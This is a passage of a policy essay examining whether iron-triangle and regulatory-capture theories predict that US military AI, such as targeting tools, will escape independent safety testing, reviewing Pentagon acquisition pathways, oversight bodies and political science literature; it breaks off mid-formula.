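# Do Defense Procurement "Iron Triangles" Predict Capture of Military AI Oversight?

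## How the Pentagon buys technology and who checks it

In political science, an iron triangle is a lasting alliance of a government agency, the congressional committees that fund it and the companies it pays. Writers on American defense often apply the term to weapons buying, and the question is whether what they have learned there supports a forecast that military AI will escape independent safety scrutiny. Events in 2026 have given the question some urgency. In June President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. In the autumn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the follow-up guidance two months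 later. The Pentagon also fell out with the AI developer Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give it unrestricted access to the company's models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes his reason, which was that the most advanced AI systems are not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. A tester with the necessary access and standing could find out whether he is right about any given weapon.

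### From request to contract

Suppose an Army division wants software that reads drone video and satellite images, marks what look like enemy vehicles and sends a ranked list to an officer, who decides what to strike. Such tools exist. The Pentagon's flagship AI project, Maven, has picked out objects in imagery since 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes how the Army has used a descendant of Maven to find and choose potential targets.

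The Army states the need and assigns it to a program office, the officials who write the plans and manage the contract. Early on, that office picks an acquisition pathway, which determines much of who will review the tool later. Since 2020 the services have had six pathways, each with its own reviews and paperwork. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) treats four of them as relevant to testing: major capability acquisition, for large, slow programs; the middle tier of acquisition, for fast prototyping and fielding; and separate pathways for urgent needs and for software.

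The targeting tool would probably take the software route. The program office would write a set of strategies, including one for testing, and then release the software in short cycles. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an invented AI program and an ordinary software program through the planning steps of this route. They found that general cybersecurity was well covered. Rules on training data, when to retrain a model, and drift (the gradual loss of accuracy) were mostly in supplementary guidance, outside the documents that a program office has to produce, so each office interprets them for itself. Their evidence is the text of the policies, and a careful office may voluntarily do much more than the policies require.

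Two pairs of congressional committees control the money. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and authorizes programs, and the defense subcommittees of the two Appropriations Committees supply the funds. GAO addressed *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a letter on the state of the Pentagon's testing office, to these four bodies. So the legislators who approve a program also hear from the auditors when it goes badly, and the value of the auditors' work depends heavily on whether those legislators want to act on it.

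The last party in the process is the vendor, such as the data-analytics firm Palantir, which in 2025 won an Army contract worth up to $10 billion for data integration, analytics and AI tools. Toh and Ayoub point out that a vendor that keeps ownership of key parts of its system can limit what the military can test. They cite a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, which had asked vendors to fill in worksheets on responsible AI. Vendors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked, and the reviewers concluded that the Defense Department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor."

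### Two fast routes and what they skip

Other Transaction agreements and the middle tier of acquisition are both ways to buy quickly, but they weaken different checks. An Other Transaction agreement is a form of contract that governs the deal with the company, while the middle tier is a pathway that governs the program, so one purchase can use both.

Congress began Other Transaction agreements as a pilot in 1989 to bring universities and other newcomers into prototype work, and later opened them to the whole department. According to Toh and Ayoub, the agreements are exempt from the statutes that promote competition, and they let companies withhold certified cost and pricing data and keep more of the intellectual property. Spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, worth up to $800 million in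 total, were Other Transaction agreements, and Hegseth has made these agreements one of two default methods for buying software. Most Other Transaction spending has gone to the primes, the largest traditional contractors, which often qualify under a generous definition of "nontraditional." About half of the agreements go to consortia of companies, and GAO has found that Congress then struggles to see who received what.

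An Other Transaction agreement mainly bypasses scrutiny of price and competition. It does not exempt a weapon from testing, so the harm to safety is indirect. If the government has signed away access to the model or its training data, testers will discover years later that they lack it.

Middle-tier programs bypass the testers more directly. For a major program, section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars production beyond a first small batch until initial operational testing is complete. Middle-tier programs don't count as major programs, and the GAO letter of 2026 raises the question of whether the law should explicitly require the testing office to oversee them. The office currently chooses which ones to put on its oversight list. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the list included 15 of roughly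 110 active middle-tier efforts in February 2026, even though the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen its coverage of these programs. The targeting tool, bought as software, would probably not count as a major program either, so the office would also choose whether to oversee it.

### Where each check acts

Weapons first go through developmental tests, in which contractors and officials look for faults in the design. Government testers then try the system under realistic conditions in operational tests. Systems built for combat also face live-fire tests of how well they survive and kill. The Army's test organization would run the operational tests of the targeting tool. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983, oversees operational tests across the services and must approve the test plans of major programs.

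The law gives the director a strong but limited position. Under the U.S. Code, the director can give the secretary of defense an opinion directly, without anyone else's approval. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a consolidated text of the statutes, includes two rules that matter for AI. Contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and a test based only on computer simulation does not count as an operational test. But Section 4171 delays production only until the tests are complete, so a system that does badly in them can still go ahead if the secretary and Congress are willing to buy it.

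The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, or CDAO, is involved earlier. It issues guidance on how to test AI and how to apply the Pentagon's ethical principles for it, but the services apply the principles themselves. CDAO also leads the adoption of AI throughout the department, and its officials described the two jobs to GAO as one. They said the Responsible AI Division was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers." There is a case for this arrangement, since soldiers will not use a tool they distrust, but it works less well when the findings support delaying the tool.

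The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons and the only one that sends certain weapons to a panel of senior officials. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Autonomous systems need approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. For the second approval, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

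At the first stage, the three officials verify, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," that the weapon will stop or request further instructions if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. At the second, they check that the weapon has been tested realistically, that its operators are trained, that the system can be reprogrammed quickly if it misbehaves, and that it will be monitored after it enters service. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgment has never had a clear definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reads it as broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.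 The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot.

If the targeting tool only sends a list to an officer's screen, it is arguably not a weapon system, and the directive would not apply. If the Army connects it to a missile battery and the officer still picks each target, the combined system is a semi-autonomous weapon. The testing rules then apply on every acquisition pathway, but the senior review does not. The three officials review the system only if it has a mode in which it can choose and strike targets by itself. Some of these systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a manned base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need," a term the directive does not define.

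The boundary leaves out a lot. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever been required to go through the senior review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still so, according to Toh and Ayoub. The lack of reviews by 2019 may only mean that nobody had yet proposed a weapon that needed one. But tools that recommend targets are already in use. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the department had relied on a lot of AI decision support to plan strikes in the war with Iran. The House Armed Services Committee's bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon write rules for such tools, which Clark called a "big change."

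Two bodies can review the whole purchase afterward. The Pentagon's inspector general audits programs from within the department. In 2022 it examined the Army's augmented-reality headset, which was covered by a 2021 Microsoft contract worth up to $22 billion, and found that program officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it. GAO reviews programs from outside the department, for Congress, and can only make recommendations. When it made 13 on weapons testing in December 2025, the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

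### Four tests of independence

People in this field use "independent" loosely, and every body described so far has some claim to the word. A safety judgment should count as independent scrutiny only if the body making it meets four tests. It answers to someone other than the people buying the system. It can get the data for itself. The buyers cannot cut its staff or budget. And it can either publish its findings, at least to Congress, or block the system.

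| Body | Separate chain of command | Access to data | Protected staff and budget | Power to publish or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Yes, below the secretary | Strong in law, weaker in practice | No | Publishes; can delay major programs |
| Inspector general | Mostly | Yes, for records | Partly | Publishes |
| GAO | Yes | Records only; runs no tests | Yes | Publishes |
| CDAO | No | Partly | No | Neither |
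| Senior review | No | Yes | No | Blocks |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. DOT&E has a legal right to see the services' test plans, but a contractor manages the repository that holds its digital test data, and GAO has suggested that the Pentagon may need its own. DOT&E's staff are clearly unprotected, since Hegseth cut them by memorandum in May 2025. The inspector general has a separate budget and reports to Congress, but a president can dismiss whoever holds the post. The Inspector General Act also lets the defense secretary stop an audit that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, and an audit of a targeting tool might well involve both.

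No body both passes all four tests and has the power to block a weapon. GAO is the most independent of the Pentagon, but it has no way to find out for itself whether the targeting tool mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. The senior reviewers can stop a weapon, but they are the department's own leaders, and one of them, the under secretary for acquisition, is its chief buyer. Even the working group that advises them consists entirely of government employees and serving officers.

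The Pentagon is both the customer for military AI and the main regulator of its safety, whereas in civil aviation airlines buy the aircraft and a separate agency certifies them. The Pentagon's two roles have moved closer together since August 2025. That month, the deputy secretary placed the Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) under the under secretary for research and engineering to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). That under secretary also oversees developmental testing and has one of the three votes before an autonomous weapon enters development.

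A military buyer has its own reason to want weapons that work, because its soldiers depend on them. This is the best argument for leaving safety to the buyer, and it is fairly strong for faults that endanger the user or lose the battle. It is weaker for harm to bystanders, and weaker still when a schedule is at stake. Program offices often blame delays on problems found in testing, while GAO thinks the tests mostly expose plans that were unrealistic from the start. Dependence on the supplier also weakens the argument. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state which needs private expertise cannot maximize both that expertise and its control over it, because strict rules reduce what the experts can contribute.

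The Pentagon also sets the rules for the autonomous weapons it buys. Directive 3000.09 is an internal order that was signed by a deputy secretary and can be waived by one. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and, more recently, waivers. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft would go further by writing the review process into law and making DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

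## What an iron triangle is and how well it describes defense

The committees that could write such rules into law also authorize the money for the weapons, and many of their members represent places with arms plants or military bases. Iron triangle theory holds that the agency, the committees and the companies stay allied because they keep exchanging money, votes and support. An iron triangle is stable by definition, so one successful lobbying effort, such as a company persuading a senator to save a contract, isn't enough to make one. All three parties must keep finding it worthwhile to give the other two what they want.

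### What each party gives and gets

Mitnick's *Iron Triangles* starts with elections. A large employer can affect how a district votes because its workers and the businesses around it depend on its success, and it can give money to campaigns through a political action committee. Legislators who want to be reelected therefore seek places on the committees that handle their district's main industries, where they can advance the bills an industry wants and stall the ones it fears. The agency depends on the same committees for its budget. Because outsiders find it hard to measure how well an agency performs, complaints strongly affect how it is judged, and officials learn to anticipate what the members and the industry want.

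Mitnick is writing mainly about agencies that regulate an industry, whereas the Pentagon buys from one. An industry has to talk a regulator out of some of its duties, but a military service usually wants the weapon already. In weapons buying the exchange looks roughly like this:

| Giver | To the committees | To the Pentagon | To the contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees | – | Budgets, approval of programs, mild oversight | Funds for their programs, protection from hostile bills |
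| Pentagon | Contracts and bases at home, travel and attention | – | Contracts, research money, early word of what it will want |
| Contractors | Jobs at home, campaign money | Weapons, technical knowledge, help in lobbying, later employment | – |

The Pentagon also lobbies Congress. *The Role of Lobbyists in the Defense Budget and Procurement Process* (Rock, 1986), an Army War College essay, cites records showing that the Pentagon spent over $2 million in fiscal 1982 on entertaining members of Congress, their staffs and their spouses. One Air Force wing flew 35 senators that year. Contractors had been billing some of their own lobbying to the government. Pentagon auditors who examined ten large companies' accounts in 1977 found that Rockwell International had claimed $17,185 for 100 prints of a film promoting its B-1 bomber.

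The arrangement lasts partly because taxpayers barely notice what they pay for it. An unneeded aircraft costs each of them a few dollars, but the town that builds it may depend on the work. The economist Reilly (2024) adds that the officials and contractors don't bear the cost. Officials gain larger budgets and more contracts to manage, so they have little reason to look for overcharges. Contracts that reimburse a company's costs also make overcharging fairly safe.

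Outsiders mostly stay out of the triangle without anyone excluding them. The industry holds much of the technical information, so officials come to rely on the industry. Mitnick points out that they also get respect from it, because hardly anyone else follows their work. In defense, classification makes that work even harder for newcomers to follow. Mitnick admits that a model built on self-interest is too simple, since many officials see themselves as stewards of the public interest. His example is Joseph Eastman, a long-serving chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission, who sincerely believed in rules that economists later judged to have protected railroads, truckers and barge lines from competing with one another. Officials can therefore help sustain a triangle while sincerely trying to serve the public.

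An office that reports faults has little to offer in this exchange. A single finding can delay a contract, embarrass a service and endanger jobs in a member's district. This is the main reason to think the theory is relevant to safety scrutiny as well as to waste.

### From Eisenhower to Adams

The best-known warning came from President Dwight Eisenhower, a retired general, in his farewell address of January 17, 1961. He told Americans to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex." The words "or unsought" mean that he saw a danger even if nobody plotted to gain that influence.

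His phrase did not mention Congress. Political scientists were already studying how agencies, legislators and interest groups worked together, mostly in fields such as railroads and farm policy. In 1964 the journalist Douglass Cater called this pattern "subgovernment," meaning a small circle of officials, legislators and lobbyists who settle one area of policy largely among themselves. One of his main examples was the division of the American sugar market.

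Gordon Adams applied the idea to weapons in *The Politics of Defense Contracting: The Iron Triangle* (1981), which examined eight leading contractors: Boeing, General Dynamics, Grumman, Lockheed, McDonnell Douglas, Northrop, Rockwell International and United Technologies. For each company, he collected information on its contracts, plants (including those leased from the government), research funding, Washington office, hires from government and seats on federal advisory committees. He also traced campaign contributions over three Congresses in the late 1970s and noted which recipients sat on defense committees or came from areas where the company had plants.

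Adams found that the companies used all these channels together, and he thought research money mattered most. Aerospace and defense work sponsored by defense, space and energy agencies took over 60 percent of federal research funds. Specialists in those agencies and companies were defining new weapons long before most members of Congress had heard of them. *Beyond the Iron Triangle* (Salisbury, 2024) quotes Adams's description of the triangle as "set with the rigidity of iron" and its members as "unwitting victims of their own isolation," convinced that they were serving the public. Adams accepted that some closeness between buyer and seller was inevitable and not always harmful. His recommendations included stronger disclosure rules.

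Adams's book documents the channels of influence well, but its evidence of their effects is weaker. Adams picked the eight companies because they were powerful and had no comparison group of programs without such connections, so he could not say how many decisions the connections changed. Rock, writing five years later, doubted that the effect on Congress was very large. He argued that by the time a weapon costs enough to attract serious congressional review, it has already beaten its rivals inside the Pentagon, and the companies can change little more than how many the government buys. But Rock conceded that company representatives have by then educated the Pentagon about the technology and supported its tests. If so, much of their influence comes where Adams placed it, before most legislators are paying attention.

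### Looser alternatives

"Military-industrial complex" is a broader and vaguer term than "iron triangle." It can cover universities, the size of the whole defense budget and the place of the armed forces in national life. Salisbury reviewed sixty years of writing on the military-industrial complex and found that authors rarely define the term and almost always use it as an accusation. The iron triangle is a narrower claim about three parties and what they exchange, so evidence can count against it.

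In a 1978 essay, Hugh Heclo called the idea of the iron triangle "disastrously incomplete." He thought much of American policy had passed to "issue networks," in which large and shifting numbers of people, such as think tank experts, congressional aides and campaigning lawyers, take part because they know the subject, and nobody is clearly in control. Mitnick describes a similar change from the 1970s on, as courts began to examine the substance of agency decisions, citizen groups supplied rival information and presidents sometimes stepped in. He calls the result a "jelly hexagon," because with six parties the industry can no longer count on winning.

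Defense has changed less in this respect than environmental policy has. Judges hear contract disputes but do not decide whether the Navy needs a submarine, and citizen groups seldom see classified performance data. But presidents and defense secretaries intervene in weapons programs fairly often, so any version of the theory that leaves them out will fail to explain some of the most famous cases.

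*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, offers an explanation for why policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in bursts. A small group can hold what they call a policy monopoly for decades as long as the public has a favorable view of what it does. If that view turns unfavorable, opponents take the issue to another committee, a court or a state government, and each defeat for the old group makes the next more likely. This account fits the history better than a fixed iron triangle does, though it is much better at explaining a rupture afterward than at predicting when the next one will come.

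Salisbury would drop the triangle. She objects that it leaves out institutions such as universities, treats each corner as a single actor and doesn't account for outside events. She would replace it with the "assemblage," the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's term for a group whose parts can join, leave or change their relations. Her evidence comes from federal research contracts. Universities had an unusually large role in these in the 1980s, during work on missile defense, while the big contractors dominated in the 2000s. She ends with the rise of technology companies in the 2010s.

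These data are good evidence that membership in the triangle's industrial corner changes. But the assemblage concept is compatible with almost any outcome, while the triangle at least predicts that contracts will follow committee seats and that programs whose work is spread widely will be hard to stop.

### Do contracts follow seats, and votes follow contracts?

Defense spending in a district can be a cause of its member's committee seat as well as a result of it. A member from a shipbuilding district will want a seat on the Armed Services Committee, so such districts will be overrepresented there even if the seat brings in no money. *Congress and Defense Spending* (Rundquist and Carsey, 2002) notes that ten states have received 75 percent of all defense contracts and expenditures, but those may simply be the states with the factories. In World War II, existing manufacturing capacity alone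 explains more than 60 percent of the differences in contract spending among states.

In *The Reciprocal Relationship between State Defense Interest and Committee Representation in Congress*, Carsey and Rundquist (1999) used data on all 50 states from 1963 to 1989 to estimate, in a single model, whether a state's earlier representation on a defense committee led to more contracts per person later and whether earlier contracts led to more representation later. They found a substantial effect in both directions for the House, but not for the Senate. The House result matches the theory's prediction that seats and contracts reinforce each other. But the data are for whole states, while House members represent districts, and a contractor that wins an award in one state may pass much of the work to subcontractors in another.

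Mayer (1991), in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting*, used previously unavailable data on subcontracts in individual congressional districts to test the belief that Congress picks weapons, and the Pentagon picks companies, for their local economic effects. He concluded that this belief was oversimplified and mostly wrong. A committee seat may still bring a state somewhat more work without determining which fighter the Air Force develops.

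Some of the weak results may come from poor measurement. Hammond and Rosenstiel (2020), in *Measuring the Influence of Political Actors on the Federal Budget*, point out that money spent in a district this year reflects several earlier decisions by different people. They found no detectable effect of committee positions when they used the spending figures from an earlier study by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler. But when they ran the same analysis on the amounts Congress had appropriated for military construction, they found strong evidence that members used their committee positions to direct money to their districts. Construction is a favorable case for the theory, though, because Congress can choose which base gets a new hangar much more easily than it can choose which company designs a missile.

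Party control also affects where federal money goes, though the measured effect is modest. Estimates based on close elections suggest that a state with both senators in the majority party gets about 2 percent more in federal grants than a state with both in the minority. The advantage in defense money may be considerably larger, but the evidence is weaker.

Another approach is to compare what the Pentagon asks for with what it ends up with. Daniels and Harrison (2021), in *Measuring Congressional Impact on Defense Acquisition Funding*, did this for fiscal years 2001 to 2020. The war years before 2010 tell us little about Congress, because emergency requests swelled the totals. From 2010 to 2020 procurement funding averaged 2.9 percent above the request, which hardly looks like a Congress out of control. The pattern underneath is more interesting:

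| Category, fiscal 2010–2020 | Average difference from the request |
|---|---|
| Missile defense | +17.8% |
| Shipbuilding | +8.9%, or $1.6 billion a year |
| Aircraft | +4.6%, or $1.5 billion a year |
| Missiles and munitions | −1.1% |
| Communications, sensors and electronics | −4.9% |

Ships and aircraft are built in large, visible workplaces, and Daniels and Harrison suggest that members of Congress from shipyard districts may explain part of the shipbuilding figure. They cannot fully separate Congress's choices from the Pentagon's later transfers. The budget request is also an unreliable measure of what the Pentagon wants, because the Pentagon can ask for too little of something it expects Congress to add anyway.

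The link from local contracts to votes is weaker still. *Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues* (Fordham, 2008) reports that most research finds ideology explains members' votes on defense and foreign policy far better than constituents' economic interests do. Fordham thinks those researchers defined economic interest too narrowly, as income from military goods and services, and missed how a state's economy could gain or lose from the wider aims of security policy. He tested the broader definition on key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000.

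The weak results may also understate the triangle's influence. A district full of military plants may elect a hawk, and some of the plants' effect will then appear as ideology in a statistical model. Recorded votes also miss the triangle's influence when a committee protects a program in its draft bill and nobody challenges it on the floor. These problems could make an effect hard to detect, but they don't show that one exists. There is reasonably good evidence that committee members steer some money home, but much weaker evidence that local contracts decide whether the country buys a major weapon.

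### Fewer companies and wider supply chains

The Pentagon helped create the companies in today's triangle. In 1993, with the Cold War over and budgets falling, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told a dinner of industry executives that the government could no longer support so many contractors and expected some of them to disappear. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, called the evening the "Last Supper." His company soon merged with Lockheed, Northrop bought Grumman, and Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas and most of Rockwell's defense business. The Pentagon later counted five aerospace and defense prime contractors, down from 51. Those five now own the defense businesses of all eight companies in Adams's book.

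Salisbury correctly treats the consolidation of defense contractors as deliberate government policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppliers lead the Pentagon. But the policy left the Pentagon with fewer alternatives. When only one or two companies can supply a fighter, the Pentagon cannot easily punish one that delivers late. Each surviving company also has plants and suppliers in more congressional districts than its predecessors had.

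In *Defense Power Games*, Spinney describes two tactics for protecting programs, both of which he saw firsthand as a Pentagon analyst. "Front loading" means understating a program's full cost to get it started. "Political engineering" means placing contracts in so many congressional districts that the program becomes hard to evaluate clearly and hard to cut once it is under way.

The F-35 fighter is the usual modern example. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all buy it, and Lockheed Martin has advertised suppliers in more than 40 states. A senator who considers voting to buy fewer F-35s will hear from the owner of a machine shop that makes parts for the plane, and perhaps from the union and the mayor. The jobs at risk are in a known place, while the savings would be spread across all taxpayers, who will probably never learn of the vote. This pressure doesn't require much F-35 work in any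 one state, and the number of suppliers is a poor guide to how many people would lose their jobs.

In fiscal 2018 Congress paid for 20 more F-35s than the Trump administration had requested, according to Daniels and Harrison, ten for the Air Force and ten for the Navy and Marine Corps. The theory would predict this, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a budget deal that year raised total procurement almost 18 percent above the request, so Congress was adding money for many things at once.

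Contractors also fought one another over the F-35. For several years Congress funded a second engine for the plane, from General Electric and Rolls-Royce, although the Pentagon said it did not want one. Pratt & Whitney, which made the first engine, lobbied against the second, and in February 2011 the House voted 233 to 198 to end the funding. The Speaker, John Boehner, came from southwestern Ohio, where General Electric builds engines.

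### Programs that lost their protection

Political engineering is older than the F-35. Adams's later work, *The Politics of National Security Budgeting* (2010), reports that companies in 48 states, and in all but a handful of congressional districts, made parts of the B-1 bomber. Air Force officers and Rockwell's lobbyists met at the Pentagon to match each wavering member of Congress with the person most likely to persuade him, such as a company lobbyist, the head of the auto workers' union or the president.

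President Jimmy Carter canceled the bomber anyway in 1977. Early the next year, the Senate voted 58 to 37 to insist on taking back $462 million that Congress had already provided for more of the planes, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 662*. Ronald Reagan later revived the program, and in July 1983 the Senate voted 68 to 30 to set aside an amendment that would have removed its funds, also according to Voteview. The B-1's wide spread of suppliers did not stop Carter from canceling it, but it probably made the plane easier to bring back.

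Three later programs are harder for the theory to explain, because the services wanted them and the decisions to cancel or cap them lasted. The A-12 was a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers, built by General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. It ran far over budget and behind schedule, and in January 1991 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled it, saying that nobody could tell him what it would finally cost. The program had been highly secret, which had helped hide its problems but also left it with few public defenders.

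The Army wanted the Crusader, a heavy self-propelled gun, and United Defense planned to assemble it in Oklahoma, whose members of Congress fought hard for it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld thought it was too heavy for the wars he expected. When word spread in 2002 that he meant to cancel it, Army officials sent Congress arguments against his plan, but he canceled the gun anyway.

The F-22 fighter came closest to a fair test of the iron triangle model. Lockheed Martin had suppliers in 44 states. In 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed to stop at 187 planes, but many in the Air Force wanted well over that number. The Armed Services Committees of both chambers voted to add money for more. President Obama threatened a veto, and in July the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove $1.75 billion for seven planes from its bill. Carl Levin, the Senate committee's chairman, and John McCain, its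 senior Republican, sponsored the amendment after their committee had outvoted them a few weeks earlier.

In each of these cases, the secretary and the service, which share the agency corner of the triangle, were on opposite sides. A usable theory has to treat the secretary and the president as separate parties with their own aims. They seem most likely to stop a program when budgets are tight, when they are willing to use their political influence, and when production has barely begun. The A-12 never flew, and the Crusader existed only as prototypes. The F-22 was already in production, and Gates ended it early but kept the planes Congress had paid for.

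The theory also fits better as a claim about companies' income than about any particular weapon. After the Crusader's cancellation, Congress moved the money to other artillery work, and United Defense got the contract for a lighter gun. Gates cut the F-22 in the same budget that sped up the F-35, and Lockheed Martin makes both. McDonnell Douglas lost the A-12, but the Navy soon hired it to develop a larger F/A-18 that filled much of the gap. General Dynamics, its partner on the A-12, got no comparable replacement and sold its fighter business to Lockheed.

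The Air Force's plan in the early 2000s to lease tanker planes from Boeing ended in much the same way. *The Iron Triangle Manifested*, a case study from the National Defense University, describes how the services, the company and friendly legislators together produced a law allowing the lease. Members of Congress, rival companies, the press and watchdog groups then objected, and investigations followed. The lease collapsed, partly because Boeing had offered a job to an Air Force official who was negotiating with it. In 2011 the Air Force chose Boeing to build its new tankers.

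With these additions, the theory risks explaining every outcome, because we can credit the triangle when a weapon survives and a strong secretary when it doesn't. To use the theory for forecasting, we must be able to predict which way a secretary will push. Cheney, Rumsfeld and Gates acted mainly on cost, schedule and the kind of war they expected, and no tester's finding that a weapon was unsafe decided any of the three cases. For military AI, the secretary's position is already known. Hegseth wants the technology in use faster, so for now he favors buying it, unlike the three earlier secretaries, who broke the alliance in those fights.

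## What counts as regulatory capture and how it can be shown

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own action, repeatedly turns oversight away from the public interest and toward its own. If a defense secretary loosens the rules on military AI because he already wants it in use quickly, and no company asked him to, the public may be worse protected, but this is not capture. An iron triangle probably makes capture more likely, since the companies in it have plenty to offer. But evidence of exchanges within the triangle does not by itself show that the people whose job is to check them have been captured.

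### Aging agencies and willing industries

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a four-stage life cycle for regulatory agencies. During gestation, anger at an industry builds for years or decades until Congress passes a law. In its youth, the agency is eager but inexperienced, and the companies have better lawyers. By maturity, the public has moved on and Congress gives it little attention, so the agency hears mainly from the companies and comes to value peace with them. In old age, it protects the industry's established practices, often until a scandal starts the cycle again.

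Bernstein quoted a letter that seemed to predict all this. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" though its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would favor the railroads more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars have relied too heavily on this letter. It records what one interested lawyer expected, and showing how the commission later behaved requires other evidence.

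The life-cycle theory is also vague about why an official would give way. Public neglect explains why nobody stops him, but not what he gains by giving way.

The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), doubted that most agencies had ever started out as crusaders. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." An industry might want the state to give it cash, keep out new rivals, restrict substitute products, or fix prices. Barriers to new rivals are often worth more than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries win these favors for much the same reason that iron triangles last: a few producers gain a lot, and everyone else loses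 too little to organize against them. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, as a retrospective in ProMarket (2021) notes.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried long-haul freight and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, all three expectations held, and the three factors together explained half of the variation in limits among the 48 states. For six-wheel trucks, they explained only a quarter, and the effect of good roads was too weak to distinguish from chance.

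A pattern like this fits his theory, but it also fits a legislature trying to balance several legitimate interests. Texas and Louisiana provide better evidence. Both states set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and thus competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. A load does the same damage to a road however many stations the truck serves, so it is hard to see whom this rule protected except the railroads.

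Stigler also said that we should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss think this did lasting harm to the field. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Even Stigler's admirers now accept that he went too far. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, names five core weaknesses in his article, starting with its sweeping claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule."

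### Why an overseer might hide a finding

The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole looked more closely at the official in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper published as a journal article in 1991. They modeled three parties: a company, an agency that oversees it, and Congress.

The company knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress, which pays the bill, does not. The agency investigates and either learns the truth or finds nothing. If it learns the truth, it has hard evidence, which it can show to Congress or hide by claiming that the search failed. It cannot forge evidence. If Congress stays ignorant, it has to offer terms that even a high-cost company could accept. A low-cost company then keeps the difference, which is what the agency's silence is worth to the company.

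The company can share some of this gain with the agency, but not efficiently. An outright bribe risks prison, and a dinner is worth less to an official than its price in cash. Laffont and Tirole assume that it costs the company 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar, where λ stands for everything that is lost along the way. Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency more when it reports low costs than when it reports nothing. If *s*₁ and *s*₀ are those two payments and Φ is the company's gain from silence, the agency will report honestly as long as

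(1 + λ)(*s*₁ − *s*₀) ≥ Φ.

Congress can therefore reward the agency for reporting, or it can reduce the gain from silence by using contracts closer to cost reimbursement, which leave an efficient company less profit. The second remedy weakens the company's reason to cut costs, and it works only because Congress in the model sees the company's actual spending. In real weapons buying, as the last section described, reimbursement can make overcharging fairly safe.

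A safety finding has much the same structure as a cost finding, since the overseer holds evidence and the company gains if nobody else sees it. For that purpose it helps to separate the legal risk, which Laffont and Tirole fold into λ, from the other terms. In this simplified form, concealment does not pay if

*R* + *p* × *F* > *s* × *G*.

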